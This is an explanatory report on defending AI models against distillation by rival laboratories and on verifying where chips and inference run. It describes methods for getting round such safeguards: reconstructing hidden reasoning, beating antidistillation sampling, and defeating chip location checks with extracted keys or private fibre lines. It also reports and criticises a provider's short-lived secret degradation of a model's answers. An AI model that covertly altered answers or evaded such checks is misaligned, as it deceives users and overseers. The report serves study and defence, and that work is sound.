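Linking accounts also lets a provider act against a whole network at once. According to Anthropic, after it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts serving Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second pool. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider that finds one laboratory's reseller may disrupt several laboratories. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one.

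A provider that traces an organisation will not necessarily sue it. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies had turned to lobbying because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Closing accounts is therefore the provider's most immediate sanction, but the organisation can then look for another reseller.

No single provider sees everything that a laboratory does. In one of its campaigns, Zhipu collected answers from another American developer's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Anthropic could see the grading and the other developer could see the answers, but the campaign's purpose is clearer from both together. A cloud company or an aggregator may hold other evidence, such as who paid.

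Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities, and that partners who had seen the same activity helped confirm some of its February findings. The three US agencies want the whole industry to share such indicators. SecureWorld points out that competing laboratories have no established system for this, and that the advisory does not specify who would run one or what legal protection its members would have.

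Looking for suspicious links reduces everyone's privacy, because a provider can find them only by keeping records of how ordinary customers pay, connect and behave. Anthropic used information attached to requests to trace some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and the same method could identify a journalist or a dissident who had good reason to use a false name.

Sharing could also spread mistakes. If companies exchanged lists of banned users, the Russian in New Zealand might lose ChatGPT and Gemini along with Claude, and would have to appeal to three companies without knowing which had issued the first ban. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing specific facts, such as a report that a card was stolen, and letting each company decide for itself.

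An investigation can also expose the data of people who are not the provider's customers. The requests that Anthropic traced to Chinese laboratories contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people who had used those laboratories' models, many through services popular in the United States and Europe. The laboratories had sent this data to Anthropic, probably without telling anyone, and Anthropic's investigators then saw it.

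## Limiting what each answer gives away

A provider that has accepted a query can still limit how many answers a customer receives and what each one contains. The aim is to keep answers useful to readers while making them less useful as training data. This is difficult because a clear explanation helps a model trained on it for much the same reasons it helps a person.

### Caps and hidden probabilities

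A volume cap limits how many training examples one account can collect. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a small Qwen model using answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The model scored 71.2% on MATH500, a mathematics test, before this training, and 67.0% after training with 5,000 answers, 77.6% with 10,000 and 80.8% with 15,000. A cap that held the collector to 5,000 answers in total would have kept the model from improving on MATH500. But the same 5,000 answers raised its score on JEEBench, which also covers physics and chemistry, from 28.3% to 38.8%.

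Ten thousand answers cost the researchers $173.28. With a cap of 100 a day per account, a collector could get that many in one day from 100 accounts. Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack, provided they make the student model measurably better at high-risk tasks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's safety assessment. Fewer than half of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February could have reached that number by sending one request each. A cap is more effective against a collector who wants millions of answers and must keep thousands of accounts open for weeks to get them.

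Closed services mostly withhold token probabilities, so an outsider has to estimate them from repeated answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that training on sampled text instead of the full probabilities only adds noise, as long as the provider samples from those probabilities without modifying them. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "Sydney" a probability of 8%. An outsider could estimate that figure to within about 3 percentage points from 100 answers, and would need 400 to halve the error.

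### Hidden and summarised reasoning

The reasoning trace is often the most valuable part of an answer for a student model, because it shows the steps that led to the answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore return a summary instead of the full trace. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's summaries were typically about 590 tokens long, roughly a quarter the length of the hidden reasoning.

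Anthropic has summarised its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4. With Fable 5 it also began summarising connector text, the remarks a model writes between steps when it works as an agent, such as a note on what it found in a file. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, paraphrases and shortens any such passage of 50 to 500 tokens.

Training a student model directly on the parts of a teacher model's output that remain visible works badly. Zhang and colleagues trained the same Qwen student on different parts of two teachers' output and tested it on JEEBench. They also tried reconstruction, in which a weak helper model writes plausible intermediate steps to fit the teacher's summary and answer.

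| What the student learned from | DeepSeek-R1 as teacher | GPT-5.4 mini as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Final answers only | 21.6% | 27.6% |
| Summaries and answers | 24.0% | 1.6% |
| Reconstructed reasoning and answers | 36.3% | 31.6% |
| The teacher's full reasoning and answers | 43.7% | Hidden |

Training on final answers, with or without summaries, made the student worse than before. Training on reasoning that the helper reconstructed from the same material improved it. The helper's own ability does not explain the improvement, since a student trained on the helper's own reasoning scored only 19.7%. Even without R1's summaries, reconstruction from its answers raised the student's score slightly, to 29.7%.

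Reconstruction did little for programming and made a Llama student worse at it. It also added nothing on JEEBench when the researchers used R1 as the helper for GPT-5.4 mini, because R1 was about as good as the teacher. The student could have learned just as much from R1 alone. Hiding a model's reasoning therefore protects little if an open-weight model of similar quality shows its own.

Javaheri and colleagues argue that even these tests overstate how well hiding the reasoning works, because they stop after distillation, while a serious laboratory would go on to reinforcement learning. They tested this with a small Llama model. On two harder mathematics tests, it averaged about 16% after reinforcement learning alone, 21.5% when it first learned from a teacher's full reasoning, and 21.8% when it first learned from a reconstruction of that reasoning. On an easier test, the model trained on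 the reconstruction did worse than the one with no teacher, but a second round of training fixed this.

The result was similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers had obtained the full reasoning of both models through a security flaw and could use it for comparison. A student model that learned from the summaries without reconstruction kept no benefit after practice. The evidence comes from mathematics and from students with at most 3 billion parameters, far smaller than a laboratory's main models. It therefore does not show how much a summary protects a large model that writes software.

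### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can also show its model's reasoning but word it so that it makes poor training data for a student model. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) aim for text that makes a student trained on it worse at a chosen task but still has high probability under the teacher model, so that the teacher's own answers stay good.

The provider does not know which model an outsider will train, so it prepares once, using a stand-in student. It picks a test of the skill it wants to protect and works out which small change to the stand-in's weights would raise the error on that test fastest. It then saves a second copy of the stand-in with that change.

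Before the teacher writes each word, the provider computes how likely every possible word is under both the original stand-in and its damaged copy. If the damaged copy gives a word a higher probability than the original does, learning that word should push a student towards the damage. The penalty is Δ(*w*) = [ln *q*′(*w*) − ln *q*(*w*)] ÷ ε, where *q* is the original stand-in's probability for the word *w*, *q*′ is the damaged copy's, and ε is the size of the change. The provider wants to know how much the test error would rise if the stand-in trained on *w*. Computing that rise separately for every word would be far too slow, but for small changes it equals the penalty.

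The teacher then picks each word with a probability proportional to *p*(*w*) × *e*<sup>λΔ(*w*)</sup>, where *p*(*w*) is the word's ordinary probability and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher is solving an equation and could begin the next line in three ways.

| Next word | Ordinary probability | λΔ | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | 60% | −0.5 | 38% |
| Now | 30% | +0.5 | 52% |
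| Thus | 10% | 0 | 10% |

Any of the three words could lead to the right solution, but the teacher starts with "Now" more often than it otherwise would. These small shifts add up over hundreds of words.

Savani and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen model as the stand-in and a Llama model as the real student. The teacher could still get 70% of problems right while producing reasoning that left the student worse than if it had never trained on it. When they instead made the teacher's choice of words more random, harming the student as much reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. The defence worked even though the stand-in and the student came from different model families, which matters because a provider cannot choose its copier's model. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to leave a mark that a provider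 can look for later.

Javaheri and colleagues retested the defence with reinforcement learning added. Their scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

| Training before the final score | Qwen student, 0.5 billion parameters | Llama student, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 40.3% | 24.3% |
| Ordinary answers, then practice | 40.6% | 27.9% |
| Altered answers (teacher 10% less accurate), then practice | 40.8% | 22.3% |
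| Altered answers (teacher 30% less accurate), then practice | 41.3% | 21.4% |

Ordinary answers had added only 0.3 points to what the Qwen student achieved through practice alone, so the defence had almost no benefit to remove. The researchers still present this result as a failure of the defence, because practice erased the damage. The Llama student had gained 3.6 points from ordinary answers. The altered answers left it worse off than having no teacher, and practice did not repair this. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that it had learned from a worse teacher, in which case the provider could achieve the same effect by selling a worse model. They doubt that any company would accept even a 10% loss of accuracy.

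Accuracy scores can also understate how much a defence harms readers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that a test of such a defence must check whether the reasoning is still fluent and usable, as well as whether the answer is right. In one of Javaheri and colleagues' examples, a strongly altered teacher model had to work out the price of a soda, which was 90 cents. It gave 60 cents, then 45, and drifted into instructions for a maths teacher.

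Other methods try to reduce this drawback. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) keeps the teacher's answer but presents its reasoning in a more complicated way. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential passages so that the change is harder to notice. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that students trained on rewritten reasoning fell to about 10% on a general knowledge test, close to random guessing. A lighter version that replaced only 30 tokens had little effect.

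All three methods alter the reasoning, but a collector can discard the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues point out that reconstruction requires only correct answers, however the teacher reached them. To prevent reconstruction from answers alone, a provider has to make the answers worse, and would presumably do so only for customers it suspects of collecting them.

### Altering answers for suspected customers

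The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI makes three immediate recommendations to American AI companies, one of which is to subtly alter the responses they give to suspected distillers.

Secretly making answers slightly worse has an advantage over refusing to answer, because a collector who is refused knows to try another account, while one who doesn't notice the change may train on the answers and waste computing power. But the same advisory reports that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An alteration small enough to pass those checks may also be too small to do much damage.

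In June 2026, Anthropic tried a form of hidden alteration for a related purpose. According to the technical document released with Fable 5 (quoted in Willison, 2026), the company would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier AI models and would not tell the user. It could do this by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It handled suspected distillation openly, sending those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

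Researchers objected loudly, and Anthropic reversed the policy within days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Flagged requests about AI development would now also fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

When a measure is secret, customers affected by mistake don't know it. Even the two-stage detector in the previous section's invented example wrongly flagged about 1,000 accounts. An innocent customer who is refused an answer can appeal or go to a competitor, but one who unknowingly gets altered answers may put faulty code into a product, or blame her own question and keep paying.

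Researchers also lose evidence. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even the visible fallback complicated independent tests. Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. With a silent change, there would be no entry to find, and evaluators might publish a low score as if it reflected the model's real ability.

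Summaries cause a milder version of the same problem, because anyone studying how a model reached its answer has to rely on another model's paraphrase. A programmer trying to work out why an agent deleted a file, for example, would want the agent's own words. *Fable 5 as an agent*, a developer's complaint, reports that customers could not opt out of summarised connector text and that Anthropic's documentation did not mention it. The developer found the explanation in Amazon's guide.

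Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* objects on grounds of trust. It accepts that Anthropic may filter requests openly, but not that it may make a model less capable without telling the user, and it suspects that the hidden measure served the company's market position more than safety. Customers outside the affected 0.03% also have reason to care, because they cannot check that they are unaffected.

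Anthropic argued that enforcing its terms through the model avoids helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". It has also said that its countermeasures should not degrade service for legitimate customers, and in early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback of any kind. In favour of altered text, Savani and colleagues argue that the threat of distillation already gives companies a reason to hide reasoning and restrict access for everyone, so an effective defence might let them show more.

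These replies justify a visible fallback better than a secret alteration. The fallback denies a suspected collector the best model's answer, and an innocent customer at least knows what happened. It works best in a narrow field. Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters frustrated a rival developer that wanted to use Fable 5 to improve another model's hacking skills. In ordinary mathematics or programming, a provider has no comparable way to tell whether a single request comes from a student who wants to understand a proof or a laboratory that wants to train on it.

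### Signs that a measure is working

A provider can test a defence by attacking it. Anthropic trained models on real transcripts with and without its summaries, and found that the summaries clearly reduced the gains in agentic programming and cybersecurity, but results in biology were mixed. According to ai.rud.is, the company described these defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

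The experiments above suggest how to make such a test harder to pass. The provider should let its test student practise after distillation and try reconstruction, since a real collector could do both. It should also test a student that only practises. If training on ordinary answers barely improves on that student's score, as happened with the small Qwen model, the test cannot show whether the defence works. The defence should lower the distilled student's score much more than it lowers scores on customers' own tasks, because otherwise the provider has only made its product worse.

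A provider also needs to confirm that the measure is running. For example, a bug weakened Anthropic's connector summaries on one of its platforms for several days after Fable 5's launch. To count mistakes, staff can review a random sample of flagged accounts. This is especially important if the alteration is secret, because affected customers will not know to complain.

Collectors' behaviour also offers evidence of whether these defences work. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, which suggests that both found the visible text insufficient. If collectors moved from a defended model to an undefended one, that would also suggest that the defended model's answers were insufficient. But the NSA, CISA and FBI report that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, so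 Fable 5's defences did not make its answers useless to a rival. A drop in detected collection is weaker evidence, because the collectors may only have moved to accounts that the provider has not found.

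## Proving where inference ran

A provider that limits its answers still chooses where its computers are located. Governments want to know whether controlled chips have stayed in permitted countries, and some customers pay for processing to stay within one country. They can rarely inspect the data centre in person, so they need evidence they can check remotely.

Suppose a company in Tokyo sells answers from Kimi K3. It claims that its chips are in Tokyo, that they run Kimi K3 rather than a cheaper model, and that it serves only permitted people. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a chip in Tokyo can run the wrong model, or run the right model for someone in an excluded country.

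| Evidence | Is the machine in a permitted place? | Did it run the stated model? | Was the recipient permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick reply signed by the chip | Yes, if the radius stays inside permitted territory | No evidence | No evidence |
| A signed statement by the chip about its software | No evidence | Yes, if the chip is secure and the statement covers the weights | No evidence |
| Recomputing part of the answer | No evidence | Strong evidence, but the checker usually needs the weights | No evidence |
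| The provider's contracts and logs | As reliable as the provider | As reliable as the provider | They name the customer, but not later readers |
| The customer's identity papers | No evidence | No evidence | Only for the account holder |

### Timing a reply

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a machine takes to reply sets an upper limit on how far away it can be. *Distance bounding* uses reply times in this way. According to *Internet Location Verification* (2018), Brands and Chaum proposed such a method for radio devices.

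To check an AI chip's location, a server whose own location the regulator knows, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark checks the signature and the time taken. Because the number is random, the chip's owner cannot prepare a reply in advance.

If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip is at most *v* × *t* ÷ 2 away. Light in fibre-optic cable travels about 200,000 km per second. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km, and each further millisecond raises that limit by 100 km.

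Congestion, a winding cable or slow signing delays the reply and enlarges the radius. The owner can also add delay on purpose to make a machine seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer than it is, because they can't remove the signal's travel time.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies the method to a Japanese company that buys a controlled chip. The nearest landmark is in Osaka, and the chip either goes to a data centre in Tokyo or ends up with a Chinese company in Shanghai.

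| Chip's real location | Round trip to Osaka | Greatest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.33 milliseconds | 933 km |
| Shanghai | 48.48 milliseconds | 4,848 km |

The reply from Tokyo rules out China. The circle touches North Korea, but IAPS considers a chip there extremely unlikely to reply so fast. If the reply comes from Shanghai, the owner has not shown where the chip is, and an inspector should ask. The chip may not be in China, because the larger circle also covers all of Japan.

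Slow internet routes can make the circle too large to rule out any location. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A round trip that long gives the circle a radius of 35,600 km, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. A regulator therefore needs landmarks with fast connections near where honest owners keep their chips.

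GPS would give a more precise position, but its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. The signals are also easy to fake, and IAPS cites researchers who did so with about $200 of equipment.

### Keys, landmarks and faster routes

The timed reply locates whatever holds the signing key. A relay in Osaka doesn't help a smuggler whose key stays inside a chip in Shanghai, because the relay has to forward each random number to Shanghai and wait for the signature. But if the smuggler extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Osaka can sign at once while the chip works in Shanghai.

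A smuggler has physical access to the chip and time to attack it, and Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia's key protection isn't designed to resist advanced physical attacks. They suggest identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish differs from chip to chip. In 480 runs on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

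Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which is a problem for a distance check because an unexplained variation of only 1% is 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2,900 km. Tee and Happel also have not shown that the pattern survives transport or temperature changes, or that nobody can simulate it quickly enough to cheat.

The landmarks must also be trustworthy. IAPS cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of them moved a machine's apparent position by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would give better measurements there, but Chinese agencies could tamper with them more easily.

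Even with trustworthy landmarks, if a system estimates location by combining several measurements, an owner can distort the result by delaying replies. In one experiment that IAPS describes, added delays moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A regulator can avoid this by using only the maximum distance that each reply time allows and treating the location as unproven whenever a reply is slow.

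The rule that a machine can never seem nearer than it is also depends on the speed in the formula. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at close to 300,000 km per second, so a chip that uses one could seem nearer than it is if the formula assumes the speed of fibre. Using 300,000 km per second in the formula prevents this, but the test can then show only that the chip in Tokyo is within 1,400 km of Osaka. That circle reaches north-eastern China, so the owner fails the test despite reporting the location honestly. IAPS expects such failures to be common, perhaps in more than half of cases.

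Some systems allow for ordinary internet congestion when they convert time into distance. A smuggler can exploit that allowance with a private fibre line, which has less congestion. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdańsk in Poland, roughly 100 km away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. That may be a small expense for the owner of a large cluster, who may already have such a line.

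Most AI chips also can't run the exchange by themselves. An unsigned technical outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains that the server's main processor must handle it, so the design has to stop that processor from copying the chip's credentials. The outline recommends taking about 20 measurements at a time, keeping the fastest, and flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

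### Location checks on exported chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to secure advanced chips with some means of detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). In November, lawmakers were considering adding it to the annual defence bill.

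The Act would not necessarily lead to timed replies. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for an inspection if they know when it is coming. The bill also doesn't require a chip to stop working in the wrong place. *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund's campaign page for the bill, quotes a clause that rules out reading the Act as requiring kill switches or geofencing.

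The chip industry has given different answers about whether location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

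Nvidia's engineering work supports Foster's account. Avellar and Grunewald report that the company has confirmed it is developing software that locates chips by measuring communication delays to Nvidia-run servers, starting with its Blackwell chips. Customers have to opt in, so a smuggler can leave the software off unless an export licence requires it.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. But the system can't detect a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship, and smugglers can divert chips at that stage.

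Data center operators can deceive on-site inspectors. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to show inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. An inspector who made each chip sign a random number would have caught the replicas.

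Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random by serial number and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline.

### Showing which model ran

A chip can also sign a statement about the software it is running, a process called attestation. When the machine starts, it computes a hash of each program it loads. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The verifier compares the hashes with those of the approved software and uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed them.

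This works for closed models, because a developer can publish the hash of its weights without publishing the weights. It proves that the chip loaded that file, but not that a given answer came from it. Proving that also requires the approved software to make the chip sign each answer. The proof depends on the same kind of key as the distance check, so a provider that extracted the key could sign anything.

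Another approach is to recompute part of the work. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking companies that run open-weight models for customers, since such a company might secretly use a smaller model or add hidden instructions.

A model produces thousands of internal numbers for each token it generates. Every 32 tokens, TOPLOC takes the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer and packs them into a 258-byte record. It uses the largest numbers because rounding errors, which differ from one chip to another, affect them least. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the numbers. This is much faster than generating the text, because the checker can process all the tokens at once.

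The main test counts how many of the 128 numbers differ in rough size, and a record fails if there are more than 38.

| What the provider did | Mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on different chips or with different software | 28 at most |
| Secretly told the model to praise tacos | 67 at least |
| Ran a different model | 125 at least |

TOPLOC made no errors in these experiments. A full mathematical proof of the computation would be stronger but is far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, an existing method would need about 23 days to produce the proof and 18 days to check it.

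TOPLOC has trouble detecting small changes, such as light retraining or a slight loss of numerical precision. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) also point out that a matching record shows only that the text is consistent with the model. A provider could get the text from somewhere else, run it through the right model once and hand over a matching record.

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by fixing the random choices. A model picks each token partly by chance, using numbers that a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they should pick the same token nearly every time, and in the experiments they did for more than 98% of tokens. The method needed only 300 tokens to distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly. The provider does no extra computing, but it must disclose how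 it picks tokens and let customers set the seed.

Both methods require the checker to have the weights. Anthropic could use either method to check that a cloud company is running Claude properly, but Claude's customers could not. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside users of hosted models also usually don't control the sampling or the internal logs.

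Researchers have since tried to reduce the overhead of these checks and how much the provider must reveal. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a record of 2 bytes per token that adds about 1% to the provider's running time, though it doesn't prove that the whole computation was correct. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider must commit to a record of the model's internal activity before learning which parts an auditor will inspect. A dishonest provider could run the real model just to make the record, but that would take almost as long as honest service.

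*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audits only a small share of requests, and the auditor needs no access to the model's internals. Random checks can be very effective against routine cheating. If a provider uses the wrong model for 5% of requests and an auditor checks 100 requests at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%. But a provider that cheated on a single sensitive request would probably escape detection.

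Some of this is already in use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model with the help of untrusted computers. The organisers used TOPLOC to check the text those computers produced. They could test random batches instead of every batch because the computers' operators did not know which ones would be chosen.

Recomputation provides no evidence of where inference ran. TOPLOC accepts records from different kinds of chips, which helps honest providers but also means that a server in Shanghai could produce as good a record as one in Tokyo.

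### Regional processing, contracts and logs

Cloud companies commonly let business customers choose the region that handles their data. A German hospital might pay for processing in Frankfurt, for example. It should read the terms closely, because a promise to store records in Germany doesn't necessarily include processing them there. The provider may also reserve the right to send requests elsewhere when its Frankfurt data centers are busy.

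The contract records what the provider promised and gives the hospital grounds to sue if the provider breaks it, but it isn't evidence of where a particular question went. Cloud companies can save money by moving work to cheaper countries, and IAPS notes that researchers developed most timing methods to detect that kind of breach.

A log is better evidence because it can list the machine and the time for each request. But the provider writes the log, and a mistake in its software could record "Frankfurt" for every request, wherever it went. An outside auditor can compare the log with the provider's equipment records and network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording the traffic of a group of AI computers in a way the operator can't tamper with. This would provide raw evidence of what the declared computers did, but the proposal doesn't cover undeclared ones.

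Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies already time servers' replies to check where data is stored. The hospital can't do this with ordinary answers, because one that takes two seconds to arrive could come from a server up to 200,000 km away, about five times the Earth's circumference. Timing a short signal works better, but the server that replies from Frankfurt may be passing the hospital's questions to chips in another country.

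The hospital would have much stronger evidence if one chip used the same key to sign the timed reply, the statement about its software and the answer. The hospital would then know that the chip that signed the answer was within a certain distance of Frankfurt and was running approved software. A customer with an ordinary contract can't add this alone, because the provider would have to build it into its service.

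### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company can also rent chips over the internet in a country where US law allows them, and a location check would not detect this because the chips are where they are supposed to be. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed such rentals in an interim rule dated 19 November 2026, which took effect on publication and allowed 60 days for public comment. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

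Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give certain companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. Access can be direct or indirect, so renting through an intermediary counts. The bureau will judge applications case by case.

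| Invented case | Is a licence needed under the remote-access control? |
|---|---|
| An exporter sends chips to a French data centre, knowing that it will rent a significant volume to a Chinese company | Yes, before the export |
| A German data centre that already has chips starts renting a significant volume to a Chinese company | Yes, for the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer |
| A Japanese data centre was already doing so before the rule | Yes, within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if it wants to continue |
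| A Chinese-owned retailer uses chips in Ireland to recommend products to shoppers | No, commercial recommender systems are exempt |

The German case is legally the most ambitious because the chips stay where they are and only the customer changes. It may raise the question of whether remote use can count as a transfer, which is similar to the question about the Fable 5 order.

The word "significant" separates a Chinese firm that rents a few chips for its website from one that rents enough to build a rival model. The bureau says it wants to control computing power at a level that can train or run advanced models. Sixteen H200 chips can run Kimi K3, but training a leading model takes thousands. A threshold low enough to prevent anyone from running an advanced model would also restrict many small customers, while one set for training would let a company run existing models freely.

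A threshold also encourages companies to split their rentals. If each data centre counted only its own rentals, a company could rent a modest amount from each of ten centres, and no centre's count would show the total.

Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, similarly requires buyers of certain chips in China to screen their own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

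The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if they file certain reports. The bureau threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

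The new rule will be hard to enforce. Avellar and Grunewald, who support chip controls, wrote a few months before the rule that the bureau was struggling to enforce existing controls with a small budget and outdated technology. They judged that even the $450 million the administration had requested for 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall. The rule adds the customers of data centres around the world to the bureau's workload.

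The rule applies to an exporter that has "knowledge" of how a data centre will use the chips. Under the bureau's existing guidance, a seller must investigate warning signs and may not avoid learning inconvenient facts. But a careful intermediary can hide those signs. Avellar and Grunewald note that US officials may also need a foreign government's cooperation to see a foreign company's records. The bureau can fine foreign companies without that cooperation, but criminal cases depend on arrest and extradition.

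Checking customers before an export also can't show whom the data centre serves a year later. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity each cloud company provides to each customer, and they rate such audits as moderately effective. They also want accredited private auditors to take on some of the bureau's work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

### Where the answer goes next

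Even perfect evidence about the server doesn't show where an answer goes after it leaves the data centre. The company in Tokyo can prove that its own chip ran Kimi K3 for a registered customer in Osaka, but to trace the answer further it would have to monitor its customers' computers.

The large distillation campaigns did not need a server in a prohibited country. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba. Presumably, all of them ran on servers in places where Anthropic was allowed to run Claude, so each would have passed a test of the server's location.

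## Marking outputs as AI-written or sensitive

Once an answer leaves the data centre, any information about who wrote it or who may see it has to be attached to the text. An origin mark indicates that a model wrote the text. A handling mark means that the text must not be shared, or may be shared only with certain people. A muffin recipe from Claude can carry an origin mark and still be free for anyone to share, and an engineer's drawing of a missile part may need a handling mark even though no AI was involved.

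| | Origin mark | Handling mark |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A watermark in Claude's word choices | "No foreign nationals" at the top of a page |
| Who adds it | Software, while the model writes | A person, or a program that judges the content |
| Who can read it | Whoever holds the secret key | Anyone who sees the page |
| What it forbids | Nothing | Some kinds of sharing |

### How a watermark chooses words

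Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Both "overcast" and "grey" would fit, and the model normally uses a random number to choose between them. A watermark replaces that random number with one that the holder of a secret key can recalculate later.

The easiest version to follow is the Gumbel-max watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson developed with Hendrik Kirchner. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes it in full. A formula combines the secret key with the last few tokens (three in the paper's experiments) and gives every candidate for the next token a number *R* between 0 and 1. The same inputs always produce the same numbers, but they look random to anyone without the key. The model then writes the candidate with the largest *R*<sup>1/*p*</sup>,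 where *p* is the probability it gave that candidate.

Suppose each word is one token and the model is considering three.

| Candidate | Probability *p* | *R* | *R*<sup>1/*p*</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 50% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| grey | 40% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| windy | 10% | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The model writes "grey", although "overcast" was more probable and "windy" had a higher *R*. Different preceding words would change the three *R* values, and the model might then choose another candidate.

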